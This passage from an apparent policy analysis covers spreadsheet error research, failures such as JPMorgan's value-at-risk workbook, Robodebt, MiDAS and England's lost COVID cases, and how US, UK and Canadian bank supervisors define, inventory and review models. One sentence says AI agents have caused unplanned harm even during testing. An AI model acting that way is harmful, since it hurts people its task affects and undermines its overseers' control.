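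People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average. In one experiment with experienced developers, three of the 14 errors were each missed by more than 90% of participants, and nobody found all 14. This affects *r*, the share of failures that review prevents, because one reviewer working alone may miss two errors in five, and more if the errors are subtle.

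People also underestimate how often they make mistakes. In another experiment, students who had just built a spreadsheet put the chance that they had made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers asked those who thought they were among the successful 14% to raise their hands, well over half did. An organisation therefore shouldn't let the builder of a spreadsheet decide that it is too simple to need checking.

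Laboratory error rates don't carry over directly to working spreadsheets, which people use for months or years and may correct as they go. Many of the experiments also used students working on short, artificial problems. But continued use doesn't reliably remove errors. In an experiment that Powell and colleagues describe, only 13 of 70 people corrected any of their errors when they returned to their spreadsheets to change some assumptions, and the group introduced new ones.

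Even a low error rate makes a large spreadsheet likely to contain a mistake. Pryor gives the chance of at least one error as

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance that any one formula is wrong, rather than the yearly chance that a whole tool fails, and *n* is the number of unique formulas. A formula copied down 500 rows counts only once. All *n* formulas are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of unique formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 150 unique formulas has a 78% chance of an error, and one with 350 has a 97% chance.

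The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, but Powell and colleagues found that they cluster. If half of all spreadsheets had no errors and the other half had errors in 2% of their formulas, the average would still be 1%, but the chance that a spreadsheet with 150 formulas contains an error would fall from 78% to 48%. The calculation also counts harmless errors. In the 25 volunteers' spreadsheets, 60% of errors changed a figure. If that share is typical, the 78% chance of any error becomes a 59% chance of an error that changes at least one figure.

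### Are spreadsheets to blame, or people?

Pryor's formula isn't specific to spreadsheets and would apply equally to the lines of code in the bank's payment program. Panko says that "spreadsheet programs are not error-prone. People are error prone." He cites four large collections of software inspections, in which professional programmers made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, close to the rate for spreadsheet cells.

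The big difference is in testing. Software companies spend about a third of their development effort on formal testing, according to his 2000 paper, after which 0.1% to 0.3% of lines still contain errors. Few people test spreadsheets at all. A program of 150 lines has a 26% chance of containing at least one error if the error rate is 0.2% per line, and a 78% chance if the rate is 1%.

Powell and colleagues put more of the blame on the spreadsheet itself. It mixes numbers with logic and lets users arrange both however they like, so even a careful reviewer may be unable to follow it. The two views are compatible, since a tool that is hard to read is also hard to test. But if Panko is right, a regulator may be able to predict failure better from whether anyone has tested a tool than from whether it is a spreadsheet, a program or a model.

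AI complicates this because it can now write the formulas. In September 2025, Microsoft reported that an AI agent in Excel had correctly completed 57.2% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test based on questions from Excel forums, compared with 71.3% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score is a poor guide to current error rates. A more lasting problem is that the finished workbook may contain only ordinary formulas. A technical trigger applied to the workbook would treat it like any other, even if nobody at the company had written or read any of its formulas.

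None of this research compares spreadsheets with other techniques when the stakes are equal. A useful study might have the same reviewers test 50 loan-pricing spreadsheets and 50 statistical models that price similar loans, then compare the losses. The audits show that spreadsheet arithmetic is often wrong. US bank guidance excludes this arithmetic when it is simple, but without such a study, the audits don't establish whether it is more or less dangerous than the models the guidance includes.

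A 2024 literature review by Poon and colleagues covers about 35 years of journal articles but doesn't fill this gap. It finds that researchers have concentrated on testing and repairing finished spreadsheets. Journalists covering the review reported that 94% of business spreadsheets contain critical errors, but that figure comes from earlier audits, which counted many errors that were not critical.

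### JPMorgan's risk workbook

Checking formulas can't reveal every fault. Pryor points out that a spreadsheet with correct formulas can still give wrong numbers if someone uses it badly, and cites the power company TransAlta, which lost $24 million after someone pasted data incorrectly. Powell and colleagues say that errors in formulating a problem may be the most consequential, and an auditor can't find those by reading cells. Among four well-known failures of simple tools, only JPMorgan's involved a wrong formula.

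In 2012 traders in the bank's London investment office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The press called one of them the London Whale for the size of his positions. The bank tracked the danger with value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January the office's positions helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new value-at-risk model. According to the US Senate's 2013 investigation, the office's reported value-at-risk fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

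JPMorgan's own inquiry, also published in 2013, found that the new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to the next by hand. The modeller had intended one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the right answer would be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every change the formula calculated and made the market look less volatile than it was.

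The inquiry couldn't determine how much of the fall in value-at-risk came from this formula rather than from other features of the new model. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the office's average value-at-risk in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The trades caused the losses, but the faulty figure removed a warning that might have led managers to stop the trading sooner.

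The JPMorgan case is weaker evidence against technical triggers than people sometimes suppose, because the problem was in the review rather than the trigger. Value-at-risk is a statistical estimate, so almost any bank's definition of "model" would include it. JPMorgan's model reviewers examined the new version, noted that the manual process was "error prone", and approved it anyway.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

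Australia pays unemployment benefits by the fortnight, and people who earn more in a fortnight receive less. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared the income people had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply evidence such as old payslips, the system divided the yearly income evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

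Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. While unemployed, she correctly reports no income and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. Her yearly income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rules, she can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. On the averaged income, she would lose half of A$850, or A$425 a fortnight. The system would therefore calculate that she had been overpaid by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525, when she actually owes nothing.

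The government had used averaging before, but officials had usually made further inquiries. Automation removed most of that work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that amount.

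A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Since a review had already found the problem, a consequence trigger would have helped only if the reviewers could also have stopped the scheme.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' records. When these differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. In some cases it spread earnings evenly over a quarter, which created false mismatches, as Robodebt did. Claimants accused of fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that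 amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. The system had made 40,195 of them by itself, and about 34,000 of those (85%) were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much they helped, but their involvement clearly didn't prevent frequent errors. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

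MiDAS is the least certain example of a simple tool among the four. Its automatic findings seem to have followed fixed rules, but Michigan had also hired the analytics company SAS to supply fraud-detection software.

### England's missing COVID cases

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, 15,841 positive COVID tests in England were left out of the daily figures and, more seriously, did not reach the contact tracers. Laboratories had sent their results as text files to Public Health England, the government's health agency, which loaded them into templates in an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template had room for about 1,400 cases, and any beyond that were lost. The people who had tested positive still got their results, but nobody called their contacts until the agency discovered the problem.

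The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the accident to estimate how well contact tracing works. They compared how the epidemic developed in different areas, since some had lost many more cases than others, largely by chance. In a November 2020 paper, they estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. That is about eight infections for every missing case, which is possible when an epidemic is growing and each infection leads to others for several weeks. The estimate depends on the assumption that the areas with the most missing cases would otherwise have followed the same course as the rest.

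The spreadsheet contained no wrong formula. Colorado's act would not have covered it, because the act focuses on decisions about individuals and the spreadsheet made none. But anyone who had asked what would happen if the file lost rows would have seen the danger immediately.

### What four bad cases can't prove

| Failure | What was wrong | Would checking formulas have found it? | Would a test for "AI" or "model" have covered it? |
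|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's workbook | A formula, and copying by hand | Yes, the formula | Yes |
| Robodebt | The rule itself | No | No |
| MiDAS | The rules, and too little human checking | Probably not | Probably not |
| COVID file | A file format with too few rows | No | No |

The cases in the table show that simple tools can do serious damage, which is enough to refute the idea that simple means safe. They don't show that technical triggers miss most disasters, because these cases are famous for the harm they did, and anyone could compile a similar list of failures by learned systems. They also don't show how often simple tools cause harm, because nobody knows how many equally simple tools worked properly.

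Suppose a government has 10,000 simple tools and 100 learned ones, and that over ten years the simple tools cause ten disasters and the learned tools cause two. Simple tools then cause 83% of the disasters, but a learned tool is 20 times as likely as a simple one to cause a disaster. Supporters of either trigger could cite these figures. If a review costs $10,000 and always works, reviewing every learned tool costs $500,000 for each disaster prevented, while reviewing every simple tool costs $10 million.

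A consequence trigger could lower the cost of preventing each disaster. If a few questions about use narrowed the 10,000 simple tools down to 500, and those 500 included the causes of eight of the ten disasters, preventing each of the eight would cost $625,000, which is nearly as good as reviewing the learned tools. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of asking the questions. The case for reviewing simple tools therefore depends less on how often they fail than on how well someone can identify the ones that could do serious harm.

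Defenders of technical triggers can reply that learned systems have all the faults of simple tools and some of their own. Learned systems rely on files, formulas and code that people wrote, and they can lose rows of data as easily as a contact-tracing system can. A learned system can also be overconfident, or work well on the data its developers used and badly elsewhere, whereas a spreadsheet that adds correctly in one hospital will add correctly in another. Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital in 2021. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. More capable systems may also find ways to cause harm that no one planned, and AI agents have done so even during testing.

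This is a good reason to expect a learned tool to need more kinds of checks than a simple one that does the same job. But the learned tool won't necessarily do more harm, because it may be much more accurate. A model trained on cases officials had properly investigated would probably have accused far fewer innocent people than Robodebt's averaging did, though the people it did accuse would have found it harder to see why.

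## How bank supervisors define and list models

A technical trigger is useful only if reviewers can agree on which tools it covers and can find those tools. Bank supervisors have worked on both problems longer than any AI regulator has. American regulators defined "model" in 2011 and narrowed the definition in April 2026. British and Canadian supervisors chose broader definitions. In November 2026, one American regulator told its examiners that a bank may rank its AI systems by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated they are.

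### The American definition before and after April 2026

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defined a model as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applied "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the definition in 2017.

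The regulators' definition of a model allowed almost any kind of input but required a numerical output. If five loan officers each rated a borrower from 1 to 10 and a formula turned the average rating into a chance of default, the method counted as a model, even though every input was an opinion. If the officers instead discussed the borrower and wrote a recommendation, the method didn't count, though the regulators added in a footnote that banks should also control such qualitative methods rigorously.

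The regulators also listed many uses of models, from valuing investments to checking that a bank stays within its internal limits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compared the old and new texts in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and wrote that a reader could take the definition and examples together to cover a wide range of quantitative tools.

In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the definition. A quantitative method now counts as a model only if it is "complex" and its estimates rest on a theory from statistics, economics or finance.

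The agencies didn't specify how complex a method must be to count as a model. A credit score that multiplies eight facts about an applicant by eight weights is easy to work out on paper, but a statistician needed thousands of repayment records to choose the weights. Reviewers might disagree about whether the score is complex, depending on whether they consider the multiplication or the statistics behind the weights. The agencies almost certainly meant to include such scores, because they also wrote that their principles apply to traditional statistical models. They also say that complexity makes a model riskier, so a bank has to judge complexity both when deciding whether a tool is a model and when deciding how much attention the model needs.

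The new definition drops the words "mathematical", "techniques" and "assumptions". Suppose a tool estimates a seven-and-a-half-year interest rate by drawing a smooth curve through the published rates for other periods. Under the 2011 wording it was a model, because curve-fitting is a mathematical technique. Under the new wording, someone has to decide whether the curve is based on any economic or financial theory.

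The agencies also excluded two kinds of simple tool by name, one of which is simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets". The exclusion covers the arithmetic, not the spreadsheet software, so a workbook like JPMorgan's, which estimated value-at-risk, would still be a model. The invented bank's reserve spreadsheet is excluded because it only adds. In 2011 it could have counted as the last stage of a model if each branch had used a statistical model for its forecast, because the regulators treated the component that reports a model's results as part of the model. The 2026 text no longer divides models into components.

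The exclusion for rule-based software applies only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the software's design or use. Suppose the limit in the payment program is $50,000. If a manager chose it because it is a round number, the program is not a model. If an analyst chose it by estimating the size at which losses from fraud outweigh the cost of checking payments by hand, a theory underlies the rule, and the program might be a model. The code is identical in both cases, so a reviewer would have to find out how somebody chose the limit, perhaps years earlier.

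The guidance excludes generative AI, and also agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing answers. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. For example, it covers a neural network trained on repayment records to estimate the chance of default from a loan application, but not a large language model prompted to make the same estimate.

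A practical argument for treating generative AI separately depends on what the tool produces. A standard way to validate a model is to compare its estimates with what later happened, and a memo contains no estimate to compare. But a bank could check the language model's default estimates in the same way as the neural network's.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The FDIC's earlier figure was $1 billion. The guidance is also not enforceable, so a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" just for departing from it. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its model risk unsafely. Those wider powers resemble a consequence trigger, but an examiner is most likely to use them after something has gone wrong.

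### Broader definitions in Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in May 2023. The principles took effect a year later and apply only to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Their definition of a model repeats most of the American wording of 2011 but allows a model's output to be qualitative.

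Several respondents to the PRA's consultation asked why. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include AI whose output isn't a number, such as a system that recommends products to customers. The memo writer therefore probably counts as a model in Britain, though not an important one. It produces prose by calculating the probability of each next word, which is a quantitative method.

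The PRA also said that if a rule-based tool isn't a model but is complex and materially affects business decisions, the firm should consider applying the relevant parts of its model rules. Other deterministic methods still need "sound and clearly documented management controls". Several respondents feared that the provision on complex tools would cover tools that banks don't normally treat as models, and asked for examples. The PRA named electronic trading and financial crime detection systems.

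The payment program checks two conditions, so it isn't complex, however much money it can release. England's COVID file, which ran out of rows, wouldn't have counted as complex either. The PRA uses an AND trigger, which requires a rule-based tool to be both complex and material, so it misses simple tools whose failure would have serious consequences. The PRA's general requirement for documented controls partly makes up for this because it also applies to simple tools.

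Seven respondents thought the PRA's method for ranking models had too many factors, especially for complexity, and the PRA agreed that firms could choose the relevant ones. Respondents also asked the PRA to set a minimum frequency for validating the lowest-ranked models, but it refused because it thought no single standard would suit every firm. A bank that sets its own frequency can save a good deal of work but can't be sure its supervisor will accept the choice.

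Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has the broadest definition. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. It defines a model as any application of "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques" that processes data to generate results. The results don't have to be numbers, or even estimates, and the definition mentions AI and machine learning.

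Institutions complained that OSFI's definition of a model was too broad. In the letter that accompanies *Guideline E-23*, OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". Institutions must identify all their models, but to reduce the burden, OSFI requires only those with more than negligible risk to go on the inventory and through full review. Some institutions asked whether they could leave out low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI left them to judge the risk from how they use the model.

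Canada's regime therefore starts with a broad technical test, follows it with a quick check of consequences, and reserves full review for the models that remain. This is close to the combination described earlier, in which every flagged tool gets a quick check. The quick check is the weak point, because somebody has to decide that a model's risk is negligible before anyone has reviewed it, and that person may have built the model. OSFI wants a "robust process" for approving and tracking such exemptions. It also requires institutions to record six basic facts about every model they identify, including exempt ones. These facts include the model's owner, its risk rating and a description of its use.

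### Materiality, and whose losses count

In 2011 the American regulators called a model's materiality important but, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, gave banks no framework for assessing it. The 2026 guidance has one based on two factors, either of which can make a model material. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by portfolio size, for example. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

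Suppose the bank has $60 billion in assets and uses its credit-scoring model for $60 million of small loans. That is 0.1% of its assets, so the exposure is low and the bank may reasonably call the model immaterial. If the finance department then starts using the same scores to help calculate how much capital the bank must hold, the model becomes material because of its new purpose, even though the technique and the loans are unchanged.

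Measuring exposure by portfolio size can hide how many people a model affects. If the average small loan is $600, the bank's $60 million is spread over 100,000 borrowers. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text referred to "adverse consequences" and included damage to a bank's reputation. Under the newer wording, wrongly refusing an applicant is likely to count as model risk only if the refusal costs the bank money.

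The PRA's measures of size include the number of customers, and OSFI's qualitative factors include effects on customers. The same credit-scoring model could therefore rank low in New York and considerably higher in London or Toronto.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The April guidance left American banks without specific guidance on generative AI. The agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance. As of early December, they do not appear to have done so.

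In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for the agency's own examiners.

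The title reflects the US government's switch, following an executive order, from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". The OCC defines super intelligence as the technologies covered by the old statutory definition of AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Under this definition, a program that helps staff draft letters is super intelligence. Examiners cannot inspect a tool for promise, so in practice they will have to rely on the old definition.

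The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify its systems by those consequences, by how much agency it has transferred to them (roughly, what it lets them do by themselves), and by how closely people oversee them. Technical sophistication need not decide the classification. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. These two systems closely resemble the invented bank's payment program and memo writer, and the OCC ranks them as a consequence trigger would.

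Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more detailed factors that a bank could consider, including whether anyone can reverse a decision, how the decision affects customers, what data the system handles and what the system has permission to do. The list also includes explainability, so technique still has some influence on the classification.

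The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, and a person "on the loop" watches and can step in. If the payment program released 400 payments an hour, a clerk in the loop would have nine seconds to review each one, which is too little time to notice much. So the OCC suggests that a bank could consider the volume of work, as well as the consequences, when it chooses between the two kinds of oversight.

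The OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are also not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Technique still determines which tools the framework covers, and consequences affect only how intensively the OCC oversees those tools. The framework applies only to AI, and mainly to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already deals with other models. Examiners therefore would not use it to review the reserve spreadsheet. Even the payment program may not be covered. The statute that the OCC cites describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which seems to fit the program. But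 the statute also describes systems that build models from what they perceive, which the program does not do.

### The four tools under the five texts

Suppose the invented bank is large enough, and active in enough countries, for all five texts to apply.

| Text | A. Reserve spreadsheet | B. Credit score | C. Payment program | D. Memo writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 | Arguable | Model | Probably not a model | Not a model, as it produces text |
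| US, April 2026 | Excluded | Model, perhaps immaterial | Excluded, unless a theory underlies its rules | Excluded |
| UK | Arguable; needs documented controls anyway | Model | Not a model; needs documented controls | Probably a model, in a low tier |
| Canada, from May 2027 | Arguable; listed if it is a model | Model; listed unless its risk is negligible | Doubtful | Model, but probably not listed |
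| OCC framework | Outside | Mostly left to the April guidance | High risk, if it counts as an agent | Low risk |

All four definitions of "model" include the credit score. The spreadsheet and the payment program are the hardest tools to classify, and their failure could cost this bank the most.

Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether the spreadsheet is a model under the 2011 wording. One would argue that addition is a mathematical technique, that the total is an estimate of future losses, and that the regulators themselves listed "determining capital and reserve adequacy" among the uses of models. The other would answer that adding up a column applies no theory. The 2026 guidance excludes the spreadsheet, so both reviewers would now probably leave it out, even though it sets the bank's reserve.

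Banks seem to have applied the same definition in different ways. In surveys by RMA, a risk-management association, 90% of respondents with AI or machine-learning tools included them in their model inventory in 2022, but only 66% in 2024, although the 2011 definition was in force throughout. Some of the fall may reflect new kinds of tool, since many banks first tried chatbots in those years and a chatbot's output is not really a quantitative estimate. But ProSight found in 2026, before the new guidance, that more than 70% of respondents didn't distinguish quantitative from qualitative models in their inventories, although only quantitative ones met the definition.

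Respondents also differed on what makes something a non-model tool. Sixty-eight per cent said such a tool produces no estimates or forecasts, and 49% said it makes no assumptions. A program that treats every unanswered letter as a refusal forecasts nothing but rests on a large assumption, so it could count as a model at one bank and not at another.

A bank could measure the disagreement by having two reviewers classify the same 200 tools separately. Say that each of them calls 40 of the tools models, and that they agree on 170 of the 200. Agreement of 85% sounds high. But two people who labelled 20% of the tools as models at random would agree 68% of the time (4% where both say "model" and 64% where neither does). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

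κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

The reviewers achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The same reviewers could answer a second question about each tool, such as whether its failure could cost the bank more than $1 million. Comparing their agreement on the two questions would show whether people agree more easily about technique or about consequences. None of the surveys here includes such a test. Critics may well be right that the word "model" is vague, but they haven't shown that "material" is clearer.

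### What an inventory should contain

A definition of a model offers protection only once someone uses it to list models. The 2011 guidance has the most detailed American instructions for doing this. Banks were to list models in use, in development and recently retired. For each one they were to record its purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. Internal auditors were to assess whether the list was accurate and complete. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies say only that keeping such information is "common industry practice" and that an effective inventory contains enough to understand the risks. They no longer mention checking the inventory for completeness.

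The PRA wants firms to compare each model's intended use with its actual use. This comparison may be the most useful entry in the inventory for a consequence trigger. If a loan officer started feeding customer files to the memo writer, it would reveal the change, even if the original description still read "drafts internal memos". The PRA also wants firms to record the conditions under which a model should perform acceptably. For example, a credit score fitted while unemployment stayed between 3% and 6% is less reliable if unemployment reaches 9%.

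In Canada, a model with more than negligible risk needs 11 entries on top of the basic six. They include its approved uses, limitations, next review date and dependencies on other models.

Dependencies are hard to record if the inventory leaves out simple tools. Suppose the credit score feeds a branch's loss forecast, the branch forecasts feed the reserve spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet's total feeds a model that plans the bank's capital. If the spreadsheet isn't on the inventory, someone who changed the credit score could look up what depended on it and find no sign that the change would affect the capital plan. Listing the spreadsheet, even without reviewing it, would fix this with little work.

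### How many models banks have, and what listing them costs

The largest inventory in Risk.net's survey is at least 33 times as large as the smallest ones. Some of that gap comes from how banks count models. Under the 2011 guidance, any variation of a model that needed its own validation counted as a separate model. A bank that fitted its credit score separately in 12 regions might list 12 models, while a competitor with one national version would list one. A long inventory can therefore mean that a bank relies heavily on models, defines them broadly, or divides them finely.

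Banks' lists of models are growing, whatever method they use. *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* reports a Moody's survey in which every bank had more models than two years earlier. The number had risen by more than half at 9% of retail banks, 16% of commercial banks and 17% of investment banks. Moody's sells risk software to banks, so it has a reason to stress the growth, but Risk.net's *Model Risk* also describes teams facing more AI work with no increase in resources. In ProSight's survey, 69% of respondents named cost as a barrier to expanding validation, 55% named talent and 55% named resources.

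At the invented price of $10,000 a year per review, reviewing every model in an inventory of 2,500 to 4,999 would cost between $25 million and $50 million a year. This is the best argument for a narrow definition, but reviewing models costs much more than finding and sorting them. Suppose a bank has 20,000 tools and spends an hour of staff time, at $100, on a few questions about each. Sorting them costs $2 million. If 3,000 go on to a full review, the reviews cost $30 million. On these figures, a bank can afford to screen a wide range of tools as long as it is strict about which ones it reviews in full, which is how OSFI's regime is supposed to work.

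Software from outside suppliers makes a technical definition harder to apply. About nine in ten institutions in ProSight's survey outsource some part of the model lifecycle. Only 2% of respondents said that suppliers describe the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well. Yet 96% had not ended any supplier relationship over such problems in three years, largely because building their own models would be too expensive. A bank may struggle to tell whether a product contains a model, especially if the supplier has built in a third company's language model. The bank can much more easily find out what its own staff use the product for.

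### Tools that nobody has listed

In ProSight's survey, 62% of institutions search the whole enterprise for new models every year. These searches usually rely on asking staff, so they find the tools that people remember, recognise as models and are willing to report. Someone who built a spreadsheet in an afternoon may not think of it as a model, and spreadsheet builders are poor judges of their own errors. A central team is least likely to know about models that run outside the institution's controlled computer systems, and OSFI warns that these may be riskier than they first appear because the usual safeguards don't protect them.

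A bank can estimate how many tools it has missed by searching twice, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Say a staff survey finds 600 tools and an automatic scan of shared drives finds 500, with 300 appearing in both. The scan found half of the tools in the survey, so it probably found about half of all the tools there are, which makes the total

600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The two searches together found 800, so about 200 remain unlisted. This method assumes that the searches are independent, but both are likely to miss a spreadsheet kept on its builder's laptop and used by nobody else, so the true number is probably higher than 200.

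A tool can also be on a list and never be validated. The share of ProSight's respondents who record AI systems separately from other models rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Forty-two percent of respondents said they never validate AI systems on such a separate list, compared with at most 13% for AI systems classed as models. As with non-model tools, lower stakes may explain part of the gap.

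Banks rely heavily on human review to make up for this. It was by far the most common control on AI in ProSight's survey, at 71%, while only 10% of respondents tested how often a system makes things up. Risk.net found that few banks formally evaluate whether human review of generative AI works, and that a third keep no logs for generative models. Without logs, a bank that suspects a problem can't check what the system produced or whether the reviewer changed it. Michigan's MiDAS made frequent errors even when staff were involved.

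A bank can also use consequences to decide where to search. It can start from the figures it most needs to get right, such as the loan-loss reserve in its accounts, and trace each one back through every file and program that contributed to it. It can do the same for every route by which money leaves the bank. This would find the reserve spreadsheet and the payment program without anyone first having to decide whether either was a model. It would work less well for the credit score, because a wrongly refused loan does not appear in the accounts. To find tools like that, the bank would also have to trace back from its decisions about customers.

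## How firms reclassify tools to avoid review

A firm that doesn't want a tool reviewed can change the tool's label, its design or the description of its use until the trigger no longer covers it. Such reclassification isn't always evasion. A bank may drop a spreadsheet from its inventory because regulators have narrowed their definition of a model, or because its reviewers honestly read the definition differently from an examiner. The bank is evading the rules only if it has good reason to think the tool belongs under review and changes just enough to avoid that review. All three cases look the same from outside because the tool is missing from the inventory in each.

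Much of the evidence about evasion therefore shows only that firms could avoid a rule. There is less evidence that they have done so, and it is stronger for some methods than for others.

| What the firm changes | Trigger it defeats | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label, from "model" to "calculator" | Technical | Mostly opportunity, with some practitioners' accounts |
| The design, from a learned score to a fixed table | Technical | Opportunity |
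| The part a person plays in the decision | Consequence | Conduct, though some of it was probably lawful |
| The stated importance of the use | Consequence | Opportunity |
| The size of the model or the firm | Compute or developer size | Conduct in tax, employment and banking; opportunity in AI |

### Calling a model a calculator

The easiest way for a firm to avoid a technical trigger is to relabel the tool. At the hypothetical bank, the lending team could rename its credit score an "affordability calculator" and describe it on the inventory form as a tool that adds up points. No bank supervisor defines a model by its name, so relabeling works only if the staff who keep the inventory rely on the form and don't examine the tool.

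Wendel (2026), in *5 Model Classification Blind Spots to Watch in 2026*, writes that rule engines, spreadsheet models and scenario calculators are often left out of formal inventories, sometimes without a solid record of why. Mark Longman of the credit bureau Experian told her that some teams deploy AI without the knowledge of model-risk staff, which almost creates a "shadow model inventory". Longman describes what firms do, but he names no bank and doesn't say how many tools are involved, and Experian sells services to the banks he describes. His account also concerns tools that went unreported, which is different from relabelling them.

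In April 2026 American regulators narrowed the definition of a model, which gave banks a lawful reason to shorten their model inventories. KPMG, which sells help with this work, told banks in *From compliance to value* that the change allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping" and would reduce the cost of controls. Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* expects that smaller banks may remove some low-risk models. But in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, a ProSight director said that banks seemed more likely to make measured adjustments than wholesale changes. None of the three reports how many tools banks have removed, so they show only that banks can shorten their inventories and have had some encouragement to do so.

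Banks' incentive to reclassify tools may be growing. In *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*, Risk.net found that most banks in its study expected supervisors to ease their scrutiny of model risk in the United States and tighten it in Europe. An international bank could then keep a tool on its London inventory and drop it from the New York one. Comparing the two inventories would be an easy way to check for this. The memo-writing tool could lawfully appear only in London, because the British definition covers tools that produce text and the American guidance excludes generative AI. But a statistical credit score used in both cities meets both definitions, so the bank would have to explain why it was missing from one inventory.

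Removing a tool from the model inventory doesn't always remove it from review. KPMG advises banks to confirm first that other controls, such as a programme for spreadsheets built by staff, will cover any tool they drop. If the reserve spreadsheet moves to a team that tests its formulas every quarter, the bank may even check it better than before. The spreadsheet goes unreviewed only if no other team takes it over from the model team.

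Renaming a tool is less likely to help a firm avoid review when the trigger is the tool's consequences. A lending team can call its credit score whatever it likes, but the same number of loans will depend on it.

### Turning a learned score into a points table

Redesign takes more work. Suppose the bank's credit score is a logistic regression, whose weights add up to the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The bank can turn the weights into whole points by deciding, say, that 20 points should double the odds. Each weight is then multiplied by

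20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.9

The points table turns the regression's weight of 0.69 for owning a home into 20 points, and its weight of −1.04 for a missed payment into −30. The table ranks applicants exactly as the regression did, apart from rounding. A clerk can now work out a score by hand, and nothing in the branch looks like a statistical model.

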